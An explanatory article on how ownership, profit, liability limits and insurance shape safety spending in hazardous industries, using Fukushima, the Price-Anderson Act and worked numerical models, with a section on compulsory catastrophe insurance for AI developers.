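# Profit, ownership and safety in industries that can harm outsiders

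## What are external harm, profit and ownership?

Some industries can seriously harm people who neither own the business nor buy from it. A reactor can contaminate nearby farmland, and a dam that holds back mining waste can fail and bury the village below. Economists call damage to such people an externality, or external harm. Laws, regulators and the competence of managers all affect how much an operator spends on preventing it. Ownership may matter too, because an owner who keeps the profit also keeps whatever the business saves on safety, while others bear much of the damage from an accident. Economists have therefore asked whether non-profit, public or locally rooted owners run dangerous businesses more safely.

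The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) ran the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in north-eastern Japan, where an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the reactors' cooling in March 2011. About 160,000 residents had to leave, according to The Shashi's company history, *TEPCO*. Just before the earthquake, TEPCO's shares were worth 3.5 trillion yen in total and its assets exceeded its debts by about 3 trillion, according to Eco-Business' *Tokyo Electric investors may be wiped out after nuclear crisis*. The government later forecast that the accident would cost 21.5 trillion yen in total, according to Lee's *Japan Invests 138 Trillion Won So Far in Handling Fukushima Nuclear Accident*, and The Japan Times (2023) reported a further increase of 1.9 trillion. The resulting total of 23.4 trillion yen is nearly seven times what the shares had been worth.

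Part of the sum is TEPCO's own loss, because the wrecked plant has to be dismantled. But compensation alone, including the cost of decontaminating land, comes to 13.76 trillion yen on TEPCO's latest estimate, about four times the old market value. Japan's Board of Audit examined these payments in November 2026, and 日本時事新聞 reported its findings in *東電の賠償に充てた国の資金、回収は最短2050年度 株価が今のままなら15年延びる 検査院* (2026). TEPCO had paid out 11.68 trillion yen by March 2026, nearly all of it advanced by the state. The state will recover its money in fiscal 2050 if everything goes to plan, and in 2065 if TEPCO's share price and special contributions stay at their present level. Even if everything goes to plan, TEPCO itself will pay only about 5.1 trillion of the 15.4 trillion yen to be recovered. The rest is to come from other nuclear companies, public funds and the sale of TEPCO shares. Economists call a firm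 judgment-proof if it cannot pay for the full harm it might cause.

### Outsiders, customers and workers

A lecturer at MIT OpenCourseWare explains external harm using the example of a person who wants a few kilowatts of nuclear power but has not agreed to live next to an unsafe plant. The lecturer describes two consequences: people buy more electricity than they would if its price included the harm, and the neighbours bear that harm against their will while the buyers get the benefit. The excess buying is usually small because demand for electricity hardly responds to price, but this does not reduce the harm to the neighbours.

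Much of the evidence on ownership and safety concerns harm to customers, such as patients, nursing-home residents and savers, or to workers, such as miners and factory hands, rather than to outsiders. Workers neither own the business nor buy from it, but they do have a contract with it. Hansmann (2006), in *Ownership and Organizational Form*, uses "patron" for anyone who deals with a firm as a supplier or customer, including employees. Patrons who know of a danger can ask for a lower price or a higher wage, or go elsewhere.

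Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, works out how far this protects customers. If buyers can see how dangerous each firm's product is, they add the expected harm to the price and buy from the firm with the lowest total. Firms then take the right amount of care even without legal liability. If buyers know only the average danger across the industry, a firm cannot charge more for being careful, so no firm takes care unless it is legally liable.

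A family living downwind of a reactor has less protection than either kind of buyer, because it cannot protect itself by refusing to buy. Findings about customers therefore apply best to outsiders when they come from services whose quality customers cannot judge, such as nursing homes. In *Structure, Behavior and Performance in For-Profit, Nonprofit and Government Organizations*, Ben-Ner and Ren (2006) expect nursing homes with different types of owner to differ mainly in things that residents and their families find hard to observe. Even there, a family that discovers bad treatment can move its relative.

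### Care level and activity level

An operator can reduce external harm by raising its care level, which is how much it spends on making each unit of activity safe, or by lowering its activity level, which is how much of the activity it does. For a nuclear company, care means spending on maintenance, training and sea walls, and activity means the number of reactors and the hours they run.

Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, gives a small numerical example. An activity causes a loss of 100 with a probability of 15 per cent if the operator takes no care. Moderate care costs 3 and cuts the probability to 10 per cent, and high care costs 6 and cuts it to 8 per cent. Adding the cost of care to the expected loss gives 15, 13 and 14, so moderate care is best for society as a whole. (The ideal is not the lowest possible risk.)

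Now suppose the operator can choose how often to engage in the activity. The first round brings a benefit of 40, the second 20, the third 9 and the fourth 2. With moderate care, each round costs society 3 for the care and 10 in expected losses, or 13 in total, so the operator should stop after two. But if the operator takes moderate care and does not have to pay for the accidents that still happen, each round costs it only 3, and it goes on to a third. The expected harm is then 30 instead of 20, even though nobody could fault the operator's conduct in any single round.

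Violations per plant and injuries per worker measure only how much care an owner takes, so an owner who runs every site well but opens too many would score perfectly on both.

### Who owns a business

Hansmann defines a firm's owners as the people who hold both the right to control it and the right to its residual earnings, meaning what is left after all costs are paid. Control here means formal control, so the shareholders of a large company are its owners even though they may do no more than elect a board every year, and do that half-heartedly. The main forms of organisation divide the two rights as follows.

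| Form | Who holds control | Who gets the residual earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Listed company | Shareholders, who elect the board | Shareholders |
| Company held by a private-equity firm | The private-equity firm's managers, who choose the board | The firm and its investors, largely when they resell the company |
| State enterprise | Ministers or their appointees | The treasury |
| City utility | The city council or an elected board | The city budget, or customers through lower bills |
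| Cooperative or mutual | Customers, depositors or other members | Members, through rebates, better prices or reserves |
| At-cost operator | The shareholders who buy its output | Nobody directly; shareholders gain through cheap supply |
| Non-profit | A board of directors or trustees | Nobody; the surplus stays in the organisation |
| Public benefit corporation | Shareholders, who elect directors with a wider legal duty | Shareholders |

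A non-profit may earn a surplus, and many do, but it may not pay that surplus to the people who control it. For this reason, Hansmann describes non-profits as having no owners.

At-cost operators are especially common in Finland, where nearly 50 of them supply about half of the country's electricity, according to Pohjolan Voima's *The cost-price Mankala operating model in electricity production* (2024). One of them, TVO, runs the Olkiluoto reactors. According to World Nuclear News' *TVO completes Final Takeover of Olkiluoto 3*, TVO's largest shareholder is Pohjolan Voima, whose own main shareholders are the paper manufacturers UPM and Stora Enso, and the owners take their electricity at cost and sell what they do not need. TVO keeps no profit, but any money it saves on maintenance still reaches profit-seeking companies as cheaper electricity, so it should not be treated as a charity.

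Under the Delaware Code, a public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people whom the company materially affects and a public benefit named in its charter. Directors of an ordinary company in Delaware, the US state whose law governs many large American firms, may consider other people only so far as this serves shareholders' financial interests, according to the law firm Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026). In July 2026 a Delaware court held that directors of a public benefit corporation need not maximise shareholder value even when they approve a change of control, which no court had settled before, according to Wachtell Lipton (2026). The protection for outsiders is limited, however, since the same section of the code provides that directors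 owe no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the stated public benefit.

### Four comparisons

People who argue that dangerous industries should not be run for profit often have a local, public-spirited owner in mind, and so conflate being non-profit, local and public-spirited. A community-anchored owner is one whose controllers live in, answer to or have their wealth tied to the place at risk. Such an owner may well seek profit. E. I. du Pont, who founded a gunpowder works in Delaware in 1802, built the family house within sight of the mills. A non-profit, in turn, may be based far from the place at risk. Battelle, a non-profit based in Ohio, manages a national laboratory some 3,000 kilometres away in Washington State. The Rochdale Pioneers were both community-anchored and, in Ben-Ner and Ren's account, essentially a non-profit. They were residents of an English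 mill town who founded their cooperative shop in 1844 because they suspected local shopkeepers of watering the milk. TEPCO in 2011 was neither community-anchored nor a non-profit. It was a Tokyo company with shareholders, and its Fukushima Daiichi plant stood well outside the area it supplied.

Studies of ownership and safety make one or more of these comparisons:

- Non-profit against for-profit, where the difference is whether anyone may pocket the residual earnings.
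- Public against private, where the difference is whether a government has control. A state company can chase profit and a private body can be a charity.
- Local against distant, where the difference is whether the people in control share the danger. Public ownership does not guarantee this: the city of Los Angeles owns part of a nuclear plant in Arizona.
- Price-regulated against market-priced, which is not about ownership at all. A regulator may set a utility's prices so as to cover its approved costs, safety spending included, or the utility may have to sell at whatever the market pays. Shareholders can own either kind.

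A single sale can change all four, as when a city sells its power plant to a distant company that trades on the open market. If safety then gets worse, we can't tell from the sale alone which change was responsible. Other transfers change fewer of them. In July 2012 the Japanese state took control of TEPCO, and a state-backed fund paid 1 trillion yen for preferred shares, according to TEPCO's records. Control passed from private to public hands, but the profit motive stayed, because the state now needs TEPCO to be profitable about as much as any shareholder does. According to 日本時事新聞, the plan for recovering the compensation money depends on selling TEPCO shares for 4 trillion yen, at an average of 1,500 yen each, but the average price in fiscal 2025 was about 615 yen.

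### Measuring disasters that almost never happen

Catastrophes are too rare for a count of them to show reliably which kind of owner is safer. In a calculation that appears in the National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014), staff of the US nuclear regulator assumed one severe accident in every 50,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). If non-profits ran 50 reactors for 40 years at that accident rate, and for-profit companies ran another 50 for as long at twice the rate, the expected number of accidents would be 0.04 for the non-profits and 0.08 for the companies. There is about an 89 per cent chance that neither group would have an accident, in which case their records would look identical.

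The cost of a catastrophe is as uncertain as its likelihood. The same staff estimated that a hypothetical accident at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, would cost about $6 billion, while the National Research Council put the cost of Fukushima at roughly $200 billion, some 33 times as much. The staff were deciding whether to require filtered vents, which trap radioactive material when operators release gas from an overheating reactor. The vents would have cost $15 million per reactor and, by the staff's estimate, prevented only $1.3 million of expected damage, so they failed the cost-benefit test. If the benefit were 33 times as large, it would be about $43 million, and the vents would pass. This scaling is crude, since the Fukushima total includes the cost of idling Japan's other reactors, but it suggests that a decision about safety measures can depend on a very uncertain estimate of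 damage.

Researchers therefore count things that happen more often: violations that inspectors find, injuries to workers, and near-accidents. For reactors the usual measure is the initiating event, an unplanned shutdown or power change that could begin an accident. Most industries have no better measures than these, but common troubles and rare disasters may have different causes. Eco-Business reported that Japan's prime minister blamed the Fukushima accident on inadequate tsunami defences, and a low sea wall causes no unplanned shutdowns before a tsunami comes. Owners also have different financial reasons to prevent the two kinds of event. An unplanned shutdown costs the owner a day's sales, so even an owner with no concern for the neighbours has a reason to prevent it, while a higher sea wall brings in nothing in an ordinary year. A profit-seeking owner could quite possibly have fewer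 shutdowns than other owners but weaker flood defences, and the usual data would record only the fewer shutdowns. A rise in recorded violations is also hard to interpret, because it may mean only that inspectors looked harder.

Comparing one owner's sites with another's also confuses the effect of ownership with the effects of a plant's age, design and location. The best studies therefore follow sites that change hands, and most of them use a method called difference-in-differences. It takes the change in safety at sites whose owner changed and subtracts the change over the same period at sites that kept the same owner. If unplanned shutdowns fall from four a year to two at reactors that were sold, and from four to three at reactors that were not, the estimated effect of the sale is one fewer shutdown a year. The estimate is sound only if both groups would have followed the same trend without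 the sale. This assumption fails if, for instance, buyers chose plants that were already improving.

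## When does pursuing profit lead to too little safety?

A profit-maximising firm spends money on safety as long as the next dollar saves it more than a dollar in expected losses. It therefore spends too little whenever its own loss from an accident would be smaller than the total harm. In economists' simple model of this, x is the firm's yearly spending on care, p(x) is the chance of an accident in a year, and L is the total harm an accident would do. The best level of care for society is the x that minimises x + p(x)L, but a firm that can lose at most A, everything it owns, chooses the x that minimises x + p(x)A.

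In an invented example, a plant that spends $x million a year on safety has a yearly accident probability of p(x) = 0.01e^(-x/20). With no safety spending, the chance of an accident is 1 in 100 each year, and every additional $20 million of yearly spending cuts that chance by about 63 per cent. An accident would do $100 billion of harm and the firm is worth $5 billion, so in millions of dollars, L = 100,000 and A = 5,000.

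At the best level of care, the last $1 million spent reduces expected harm by $1 million. For society, with L = 100,000, this means that p(x)L/20 = 1, so e^(x/20) = L/2,000 = 50 and x = 20 ln 50, or $78.2 million. The firm stands to lose $5 billion, so the same calculation with L = 5,000 gives $18.3 million. If an accident would also cost the firm $2 billion in future output from the wrecked plant, the firm stands to lose $7 billion and spends $25.1 million.

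| What counts as the loss | Amount at stake ($ million) | Yearly spending on care ($ million) | Yearly odds of an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| All harm, to anyone | 100,000 | 78.2 | 1 in 5,000 |
| The firm's assets | 5,000 | 18.3 | 1 in 250 |
| The firm's assets and lost output | 7,000 | 25.1 | 1 in 350 |

The firm saves about $60 million a year by spending $18.3 million on safety instead of $78.2 million, but the expected harm rises from $20 million a year to $400 million. If a manager chose the level of spending that is best for society, the firm's own costs, including its expected losses, would rise from $38 million to $79 million a year. Shareholders would pay the extra $41 million a year, and almost all of the benefit would go to other people.

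The activity level is also too high. At the firm's chosen level of care, the plant costs society $418 million a year in care and expected harm, but the firm only $38 million. If the plant earns $100 million a year before these costs, its owners will keep it open and may build another.

With this formula, doubling what the firm has at stake halves the odds of an accident, and a firm with less than $2 billion at stake spends nothing on safety. A different formula would change those numbers, but a firm with less to lose would still have less reason to take care.

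### Firms that cannot pay

The firm in the example is judgment-proof. Shavell analysed such firms in a 1986 paper, and economists have since tested and amended the theory. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, reviews this research in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025). He reports strong evidence from studies of environmental damage that firms take less care when they could not pay for the harm. A large company can also escape paying by putting its most dangerous business into a small subsidiary, if courts do not hold the parent liable.

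The risk of bankruptcy can also encourage safety, because it makes preventing accidents slightly cheaper for a firm's owners. If an accident bankrupts the firm, its remaining money goes to the victims, so the owners would have lost the money spent on prevention anyway. This effect is negligible for rare disasters. If the chance of a disaster is 1 in 250, a dollar spent on prevention still costs the owners 99.6 cents on average.

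Owners may also expect the state to help after a disaster, because a government cannot credibly promise to let an essential industry collapse or to leave victims without relief. Even if the government later recovers its money, the firm has used public emergency services and public credit. Owners who count on this help have less reason to prevent the disaster.

Ramseyer, a scholar of Japanese law, applied the theory to Japan in *Why Power Companies Build Nuclear Reactors on Fault Lines* (2012). Japanese law sets no limit on what a nuclear operator owes its victims, but shareholders cannot lose more than the company is worth. Ramseyer argues that TEPCO built its reactors where and how it did because it would never have to pay the full cost of a meltdown. TEPCO was later unable to pay, but this does not show that its managers reasoned this way, since they may have misjudged the danger. Ramseyer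 does not think public ownership would solve the problem either, because elections give politicians much the same reasons to take the risk.

### A legal limit on liability: the Price-Anderson Act

US law limits what a nuclear operator can lose. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because utilities largely refused to build reactors without affordable insurance. Dubin and Rothwell (1987), in *Preparing for the Improbable*, describe how the Act worked thirty years later. Private insurers covered the first $160 million of damage outside the plant. If the damage was greater, every reactor owner in the country had to pay up to $5 million per reactor, which would have raised about $500 million more. The plant's owner, builders and suppliers were not liable for damage above roughly $660 million. In return, operators accepted strict liability for serious accidents, so victims did not have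 to prove that anyone had been careless.

By 2024 the private layer had grown to $500 million per site and the levy to about $158 million per reactor, for a total of roughly $16 billion. The levy is still the same for safe reactors as for dangerous ones.

In 1987, the owner of a wrecked reactor would have paid the same $5 million levy as owners elsewhere in the country. If the levy had been its only possible loss, the firm in the worked example would have spent nothing on care. But real owners stood to lose much more through damage to their own plants and lost income. When a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted in March 1979, its owner, General Public Utilities, lost more than the public did, according to Dubin and Rothwell. The company arranged $412 million of credit to pay for replacement power and faced a clean-up bill estimated at $1 billion. State regulators also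 stopped it from earning a return on the undamaged reactor next door until that reactor restarted in October 1985.

Dubin and Rothwell modelled whether a bigger levy would make owners more careful. After Three Mile Island, the federal regulator had ordered plants to install clearer control-room displays, better emergency procedures and emergency centres, but had set no common deadline. An owner could save money by waiting, because the equipment would get cheaper as other plants installed it. In the model, the equipment costs $17 million at first, and half of that cost falls by 10 per cent a year. Installing it reduces the yearly chance of an accident from 0.03 to 0.027 per cent. The owner picks the installation date that is best for its own finances. The table gives the resulting delay in years.

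| Maximum levy per reactor | Delay if all owners pay the same | Delay if installing the equipment cuts the levy by 30% |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 3.81 | 3.64 |
| $65 million | 3.58 | 1.65 |
| $105 million | 3.43 | 0.54 |

Raising a uniform levy to 21 times its old level leads owners to install safety equipment less than five months sooner. Adding a discount for safer reactors leads them to install it almost three years sooner still. The uniform levy has little effect because each owner pays after an accident at any of about 100 reactors, and its own equipment barely changes the chance of that. On the paper's assumptions, the equipment lowers an owner's expected payments under a uniform $105 million levy by about $3,000 a year. A 30 per cent discount would save the owner $31.5 million whenever any reactor had an accident. Since there is about a 3 per cent chance of that each year, the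 discount is worth about $945,000 a year.

These delays come from a model and depend on its assumptions, including the guess that the equipment cuts the risk by a tenth. Dubin and Rothwell also studied actual installations and found that owners whose plants had more faults and errors leading to long shutdowns installed the new displays sooner. This supports their view that owners respond to their own risk. A Senate bill in the mid-1980s would have allowed lower levies for less hazardous reactors, but it did not pass.

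### Short horizons, hidden safety and races

A firm that could pay for all the harm it might cause may still spend too little on safety, because its managers will probably have left before anything happens. If the chance of an accident is 1 in 250 each year, a manager who stays for five years has a 98 per cent chance of seeing none. Spending $18.3 million a year instead of $78.2 million adds about $300 million to the firm's profits over those five years, and the manager's bonus may depend on those profits. The problem is worse when harm takes decades to appear, because the firm may no longer exist when the claims arrive. Workers exposed to asbestos in the 1950s and 1960s, for example, brought their largest lawsuits long afterwards.

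Shavell showed that customers reward safety only when they can see it. Trout gives the example of AI chatbots that state falsehoods. Customers notice and suffer from these errors, so a company that gets rid of them will win business. Work on preventing a rare catastrophe brings no comparable advantage. Nor does reactor safety for an electricity company, because households cannot tell how well a distant reactor is maintained and have little to fear from it.

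Competition can reduce safety spending further. Safety research is often expensive at the start and easy for rivals to copy, so each firm prefers to let another pay for it. A struggling firm may also fear its competitors more than it fears an accident. Evans and Gilpatric, economists whose model Trout discusses, compare firms that risk bankruptcy from low earnings with firms that risk it from causing an accident. If low earnings are the main danger, the firm takes even less care than the judgment-proof model predicts, but if accidents are the main danger, it may take more care than is best for society, because bankruptcy would also cost the owners their future profits.

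To see how strong this effect might be, suppose that in the worked example each extra $1 million a year spent on safety raises the chance that a rival drives the firm out of business by 0.01 percentage points. For a firm worth $5 billion, that adds an expected cost of $500,000 to each $1 million spent on safety. The firm then spends $10.2 million a year instead of $18.3 million, and the chance of an accident rises from 1 in 250 to 1 in 167.

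Competition does not always have this effect in practice. One study Trout cites found that firms in more concentrated industries, which face less competition, invested more in controlling pollution, but later work contradicted it. The evidence on financial distress is more consistent. Firms with thin profit margins tend to have less safe products or more injured workers.

### How profit can pay for safety

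The argument that profit makes plants safer starts from the output a plant loses when it stops running. Wilson (2007), a Harvard physicist, argues in the letter *Nuclear power challenges and alternatives* that the safest way to run a plant, short of closing it, is smoothly and continuously, and that this is also the most profitable way. Wilson credits the industry's own efforts with raising the share of time that US plants were available to run from 60 per cent in the 1970s to 92 per cent. Wilson also recalls that Anatoly Alexandrov, president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, said an accident like Three Mile Island could happen only in America, where profits came before safety. Wilson warned Soviet audiences that anyone who believed this was inviting a serious accident within a decade, and the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986.

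Chernobyl shows that removing the profit motive is not enough to make reactors safe. But Soviet reactors differed from American ones in design, secrecy and regulation as well as ownership, so we cannot use the comparison to measure how much profit contributed to safety in the United States. Availability figures and counts of unplanned shutdowns cover only problems that stop a plant from running. *Lessons Learned from “Lessons Learned”* (Blandford and May, 2012) examined which improvements the nuclear industry made after accidents and near-accidents. Operators adopted changes that also made their plants more efficient, such as standard operating procedures, more often than changes that cost money immediately to prevent an uncertain disaster, such as better flood defences. In the worked example, too, $2 billion of lost output adds less than $7 million to yearly spending on care, but the shortfall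 is about $60 million.

Insurers give owners a further reason to be careful. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool of companies that sells the private layer of Price-Anderson cover, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and charges more for those it considers riskier. Its judgments seem to be good. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 reactor-years, while the government's main safety study had estimated once in 20,000. According to Trout, a 1992 review of actual events showed that the insurers' estimate was closer.

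However, insurers were already covering Three Mile Island when its reactor melted. The financial incentive was also small. In 1987 the average premium was about $800,000 a year, and a plant's safety record could lower it by up to 20 per cent or raise it by up to 30 per cent. A plant with the worst record would therefore pay only about $400,000 a year more than one with the best, while a single set of safety equipment could cost $17 million.

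After the accident at Three Mile Island, reactor owners realized that a disaster at one plant could ruin them all, because the public and the government would turn against the whole industry. Rees describes what followed in *Hostages of Each Other*. The owners founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants, collects good practices and rates each operator. Blandford and May report that the industry pays for the Institute and keeps the ratings of individual plants private, so the pressure comes mainly from other nuclear executives. A company must also belong to the Institute to buy insurance from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by the plant operators, which uses the Institute's inspections in setting premiums. Trout, citing Rees, describes a case in which the Institute forced out a plant owner's chief executive and chief operating officer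 by passing damaging information to the federal regulator.

To see why this might work, suppose that an accident at the plant in the worked example would also cost 49 other owners $1 billion each in lost business. Left to itself, the firm ignores that $49 billion. If the other owners can make it take their losses as seriously as its own, it has $56 billion at stake, including its own lost output. It then spends $66.6 million a year on safety, and the odds of an accident fall from 1 in 350 to 1 in 2,800. That spending is fairly close to what is best for the neighbours, even though nobody in the example cares about them.

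Trout, drawing on Rees and others, considers the American nuclear industry unusually effective at regulating itself. But reactor owners began policing one another only after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, even though Congress had required them since 1975 to share the cost of one another's accidents. This self-regulation depends on the government's power to revoke licences and threaten stricter rules. Owners who share a reputation also have a reason to hide problems as well as to fix them. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, embarrassing facts about both companies began to come out, and other nuclear companies pressed them to settle.

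### Compulsory insurance

A government can also require dangerous firms to insure against harm that they could not pay for. The insurer charges roughly what it expects to pay out, so the firm pays for a possible disaster through regular premiums and cannot avoid paying by going bankrupt. Few firms with too little money to pay for a disaster would buy this insurance voluntarily, because it mostly protects other people.

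Insurance improves safety only if the firm's premium depends on its care. Suppose the law limits the liability of the firm in the worked example to $20 billion and requires it to insure for the full amount, ignoring lost output. If the insurer observes the firm's care perfectly and sets the premium to match the risk exactly, the firm spends $46.1 million a year on care and the odds of an accident are 1 in 1,000. If the insurer charges a flat premium, the firm loses nothing by having an accident, so it spends nothing on care and the odds are 1 in 100, which is worse than with no insurance. Economists call this weakened incentive to take care moral hazard.

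In the research that Trout reviews, insurance against frequent, minor pollution sometimes made firms less careful or helped only slightly, while insurance against disasters such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks appears to have reduced harm. An insurer with billions at risk on one client has good reason to inspect that client closely, and much less reason to inspect thousands of small ones.

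Trout proposes compulsory insurance for the companies that build the most advanced AI systems. Whether these companies are judgment-proof (unable to pay for the harm they cause) matters less than one might expect. Trout takes $20 billion as roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company, and finds that in 2025 the largest technology companies could have paid that much themselves, while several start-ups probably could not. Trout also doubts that the heads of OpenAI and xAI, two leading AI developers, would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion or even $80 billion in cash. But a catastrophe could do far more than $20 billion of harm, and a company with hundreds of billions in assets would still be judgment-proof if the damage ran into the trillions.

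In Trout's view, AI companies underspend on safety mainly because they are racing for customers, rivals can easily copy their safety research, the industry shares a reputation, and founders are optimistic. The company that builds the most powerful system fastest may well be the one that most underestimates the danger. A weak insurance requirement, such as one covering every kind of AI accident up to about $100 million, would do little to fix these problems. Insurers would exclude catastrophes wherever the rules allowed, and the biggest companies would insure themselves through their own insurance subsidiaries.

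Trout therefore recommends requiring only a few leading developers to insure against named catastrophes, for at least about $2 billion each, and forbidding them to insure through their own subsidiaries. After talking with insurers, Trout expects hardly any to offer much more than $500 million of this cover. The developers would then have to form a mutual insurer, as nuclear operators have, unless the government pushed insurers into a joint pool. Trout prefers a mutual because its members would gain from any reduction in losses, could share safety research and would have a reason to police one another.

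The premium on a $2 billion policy would do little by itself. Even if it perfectly reflected the care taken by the firm in the worked example, the policy would add only $2 billion to the $5 billion already at stake and reduce the risk from 1 in 250 to 1 in 350. Most of the benefit would have to come from inspections, joint research and conditions on cover, which a mutual could in principle provide. But its members would own it and could vote for lenient rules if they all wanted to move fast. Trout would require the insurer to hold a high financial-strength rating, to make it harder for it to give in to pressure to underprice the risk.

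Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers can tell a careful AI company from a careless one. Trout accepts that this will be hard, but replies that insurers can refuse to cover companies that lack certain protections and can charge more to those that operate on a larger scale. Charging by scale would discourage companies from operating on a larger scale even if insurers could not judge how careful they were. Insurers might also reduce lawsuits instead of accidents. Some cyber insurers, for example, have hired lawyers who hide damaging information about security failures. Trout therefore favours strict liability, under which a firm pays whether or not anyone can prove it was careless. Insurance could reduce the risk of human extinction only indirectly, by making smaller catastrophes less likely, because no policy could pay out after extinction.

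### When profit is enough

The profit motive is best at preventing faults that stop production and happen often enough for managers, customers and insurers to learn from them. It can also lead a firm to do enough to prevent rare disasters if the firm can pay for all the harm, the courts will make it pay, and its managers expect to be held responsible for the result. In the worked example, a firm with $100 billion at stake spends exactly the amount on safety that is best for society.

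Pursuing profit leads to too little safety when the harm to outsiders is many times what the firm is worth or what the law makes it pay. The shortfall is greater if an accident would probably happen under a later manager, or if falling behind a rival is the more immediate danger. Insurers and other firms in the industry can make up part of the shortfall, but only if they can see how careful a firm is and can punish it for carelessness.

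The model assumes only that the people in control base their decisions on the firm's own finances. A non-profit with $5 billion of assets that was run the same way would also spend $18.3 million a year.

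## Why might a non-profit or local owner be safer, and why might it not?

The managers of a non-profit cannot take home the money they save by cutting corners. Patients, parents and donors may therefore be right to trust non-profits more than companies. People who live near a dangerous plant have much less reason for that trust, because a manager who gains nothing by neglecting their safety may still have no reason to spend money on it. Local owners have a reason to spend it, since an accident would hurt them too, but they may also depend on the plant for wages and taxes.

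### Buyers who cannot judge quality

In a 1980 article, *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise*, Hansmann gave what became the leading explanation of why non-profit businesses exist. Some buyers cannot tell whether they are getting what they paid for. A donor who pays for famine relief abroad does not see whether the food arrives, and parents cannot watch the nursery all day. A seller who keeps the profit can take their money and deliver something worse than promised. Hansmann called this problem contract failure, and argued that buyers can trust a non-profit more because the people in charge are not allowed to keep the profits. Hwang and Lund, writing for the University of Oxford Faculty of Law (2025), say, for example, that students may prefer a non-profit college because they expect it to put education before profit. They call Hansmann's theory elegant but say that the world has changed since.

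*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) argues the opposite. Poor service saves effort as well as money, so a non-profit manager who wants an easier life will also provide it if nobody can tell. Buyers cannot rely on the non-profit label either, because untrustworthy providers can register as non-profits. This objection is strong if managers care only about income and leisure, but non-profit status can still make a difference if some also care about their reputation or the people they serve.

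### Weaker reasons to cheat

Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs*, explain why a non-profit may have less reason to cut quality. In their model, an entrepreneur first decides whether to set up a non-profit or an ordinary firm, then sells a service, and only then chooses its quality, which no court can check. The owner of a firm keeps any savings from lower quality as cash. The head of a non-profit can spend them only on perks such as better offices, longer holidays and free meals, which are worth less to that person than the same amount of cash. Poor quality also hurts the entrepreneur's reputation or conscience.

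Suppose that cutting a corner saves $100,000, but the guilt and lost reputation feel to the entrepreneur like losing $70,000. The owner of a for-profit firm keeps the savings and comes out $30,000 ahead. The head of a non-profit can take the savings only as perks. If a dollar of perks is worth 50 cents to the entrepreneur, the savings are worth $50,000, which is less than the $70,000 loss, so the head of a non-profit does not cut the corner. Buyers foresee this and pay the non-profit more, which is why even a selfish entrepreneur may choose to set one up.

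Glaeser and Shleifer's model also implies that non-profits will be rare in very profitable industries, where perquisites are a poor substitute for the cash a founder gives up. The promise of non-profit status is also worthless if the founder can later convert the organization into a for-profit firm and keep the money. American law limits this, though Glaeser and Shleifer acknowledge some abuses.

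There is some evidence that non-profit managers have weaker financial incentives. SIOE, a society of economists who study institutions, describes Ballou and Weisbrod's comparison of hospital chief executives. Those at non-profit and government hospitals received more of their pay as salary and less as bonuses than those at for-profit hospitals.

### Harm to people who are not customers

Glaeser and Shleifer's result requires that cheating hurt a buyer, employee or donor, that it bring in money, and that it have a non-financial downside for the entrepreneur. A leak that harms only the neighbours does not meet the first condition. The neighbours pay the plant nothing, so an entrepreneur cannot charge more by promising to protect them, and has no commercial reason to set up a non-profit for their sake. *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations* argues that even donors and customers need different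 kinds of protection, and that Hansmann's theory fits only donors. Outsiders, who neither donate nor buy, are even less like the people the theory was meant for.

If the manager also has no personal concern for the neighbours, the non-profit in the worked example spends the same $18.3 million a year on safety as the firm. A manager who values a dollar of the organisation's surplus at 50 cents also values a dollar of its losses at 50 cents, so the manager's preferred level of safety spending stays the same.

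Now suppose the manager would give up 5 cents of personal cash to spare outsiders a dollar of harm. If this person owned a firm, they would put a weight of 0.05 on harm beyond the firm's assets and spend $31.7 million a year, and the odds of an accident would be about 1 in 490. At a non-profit, the manager values 5 cents of personal cash as much as 10 cents of the organisation's money, so the weight rises to 0.1. The non-profit spends $39.6 million and the odds fall to 1 in 725. The ban on paying out profit doubles the weight the manager puts on harm to outsiders, but this makes no difference if the manager doesn't care about them at all.

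| Who decides | Amount at stake ($ million) | Yearly spending on care ($ million) | Yearly odds of an accident | Expected harm per year ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A firm, or a non-profit with no concern for outsiders | 5,000 | 18.3 | 1 in 250 | 400 |
| An owner who puts a weight of 0.1 on harm beyond its assets | 14,500 | 39.6 | 1 in 725 | 138 |
| Local owners who bear 30% of that harm | 33,500 | 56.4 | 1 in 1,675 | 60 |
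| An owner who counts all harm in full | 100,000 | 78.2 | 1 in 5,000 | 20 |

Even a weight of 0.1 on harm to outsiders removes about two-thirds of the expected harm, because the total harm is 20 times what the operator has to lose. *Nonprofits and the Scope of Government* (Eggleston, 2024) finds the same pattern in a more general model, in which a non-profit cares partly about its surplus, partly about the benefit to society and partly about aims of its own, such as spreading a religion. The non-profit cuts costs exactly as a for-profit firm would if it gives no weight to the benefit to society, and makes the best choice for society if it gives that benefit full weight.

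The case for a non-profit operator depends on whom its managers care about. Non-profits may attract people who want to do good, but these people may care mostly about those the organisation serves. Burbano and Ostler (2018), in *Differences in Misconduct by Nonprofit, Public, and For-profit Organizations*, found signs of this in American liver transplants. Until March 2002, patients in intensive care went to the top of the queue for a liver, so hospitals could move a patient up by exaggerating the need for intensive care. A clinical score of how ill each patient was then replaced that rule. The share of transplant patients from intensive care fell from 23 to 11 per cent, even though transplant patients were on average sicker than before.

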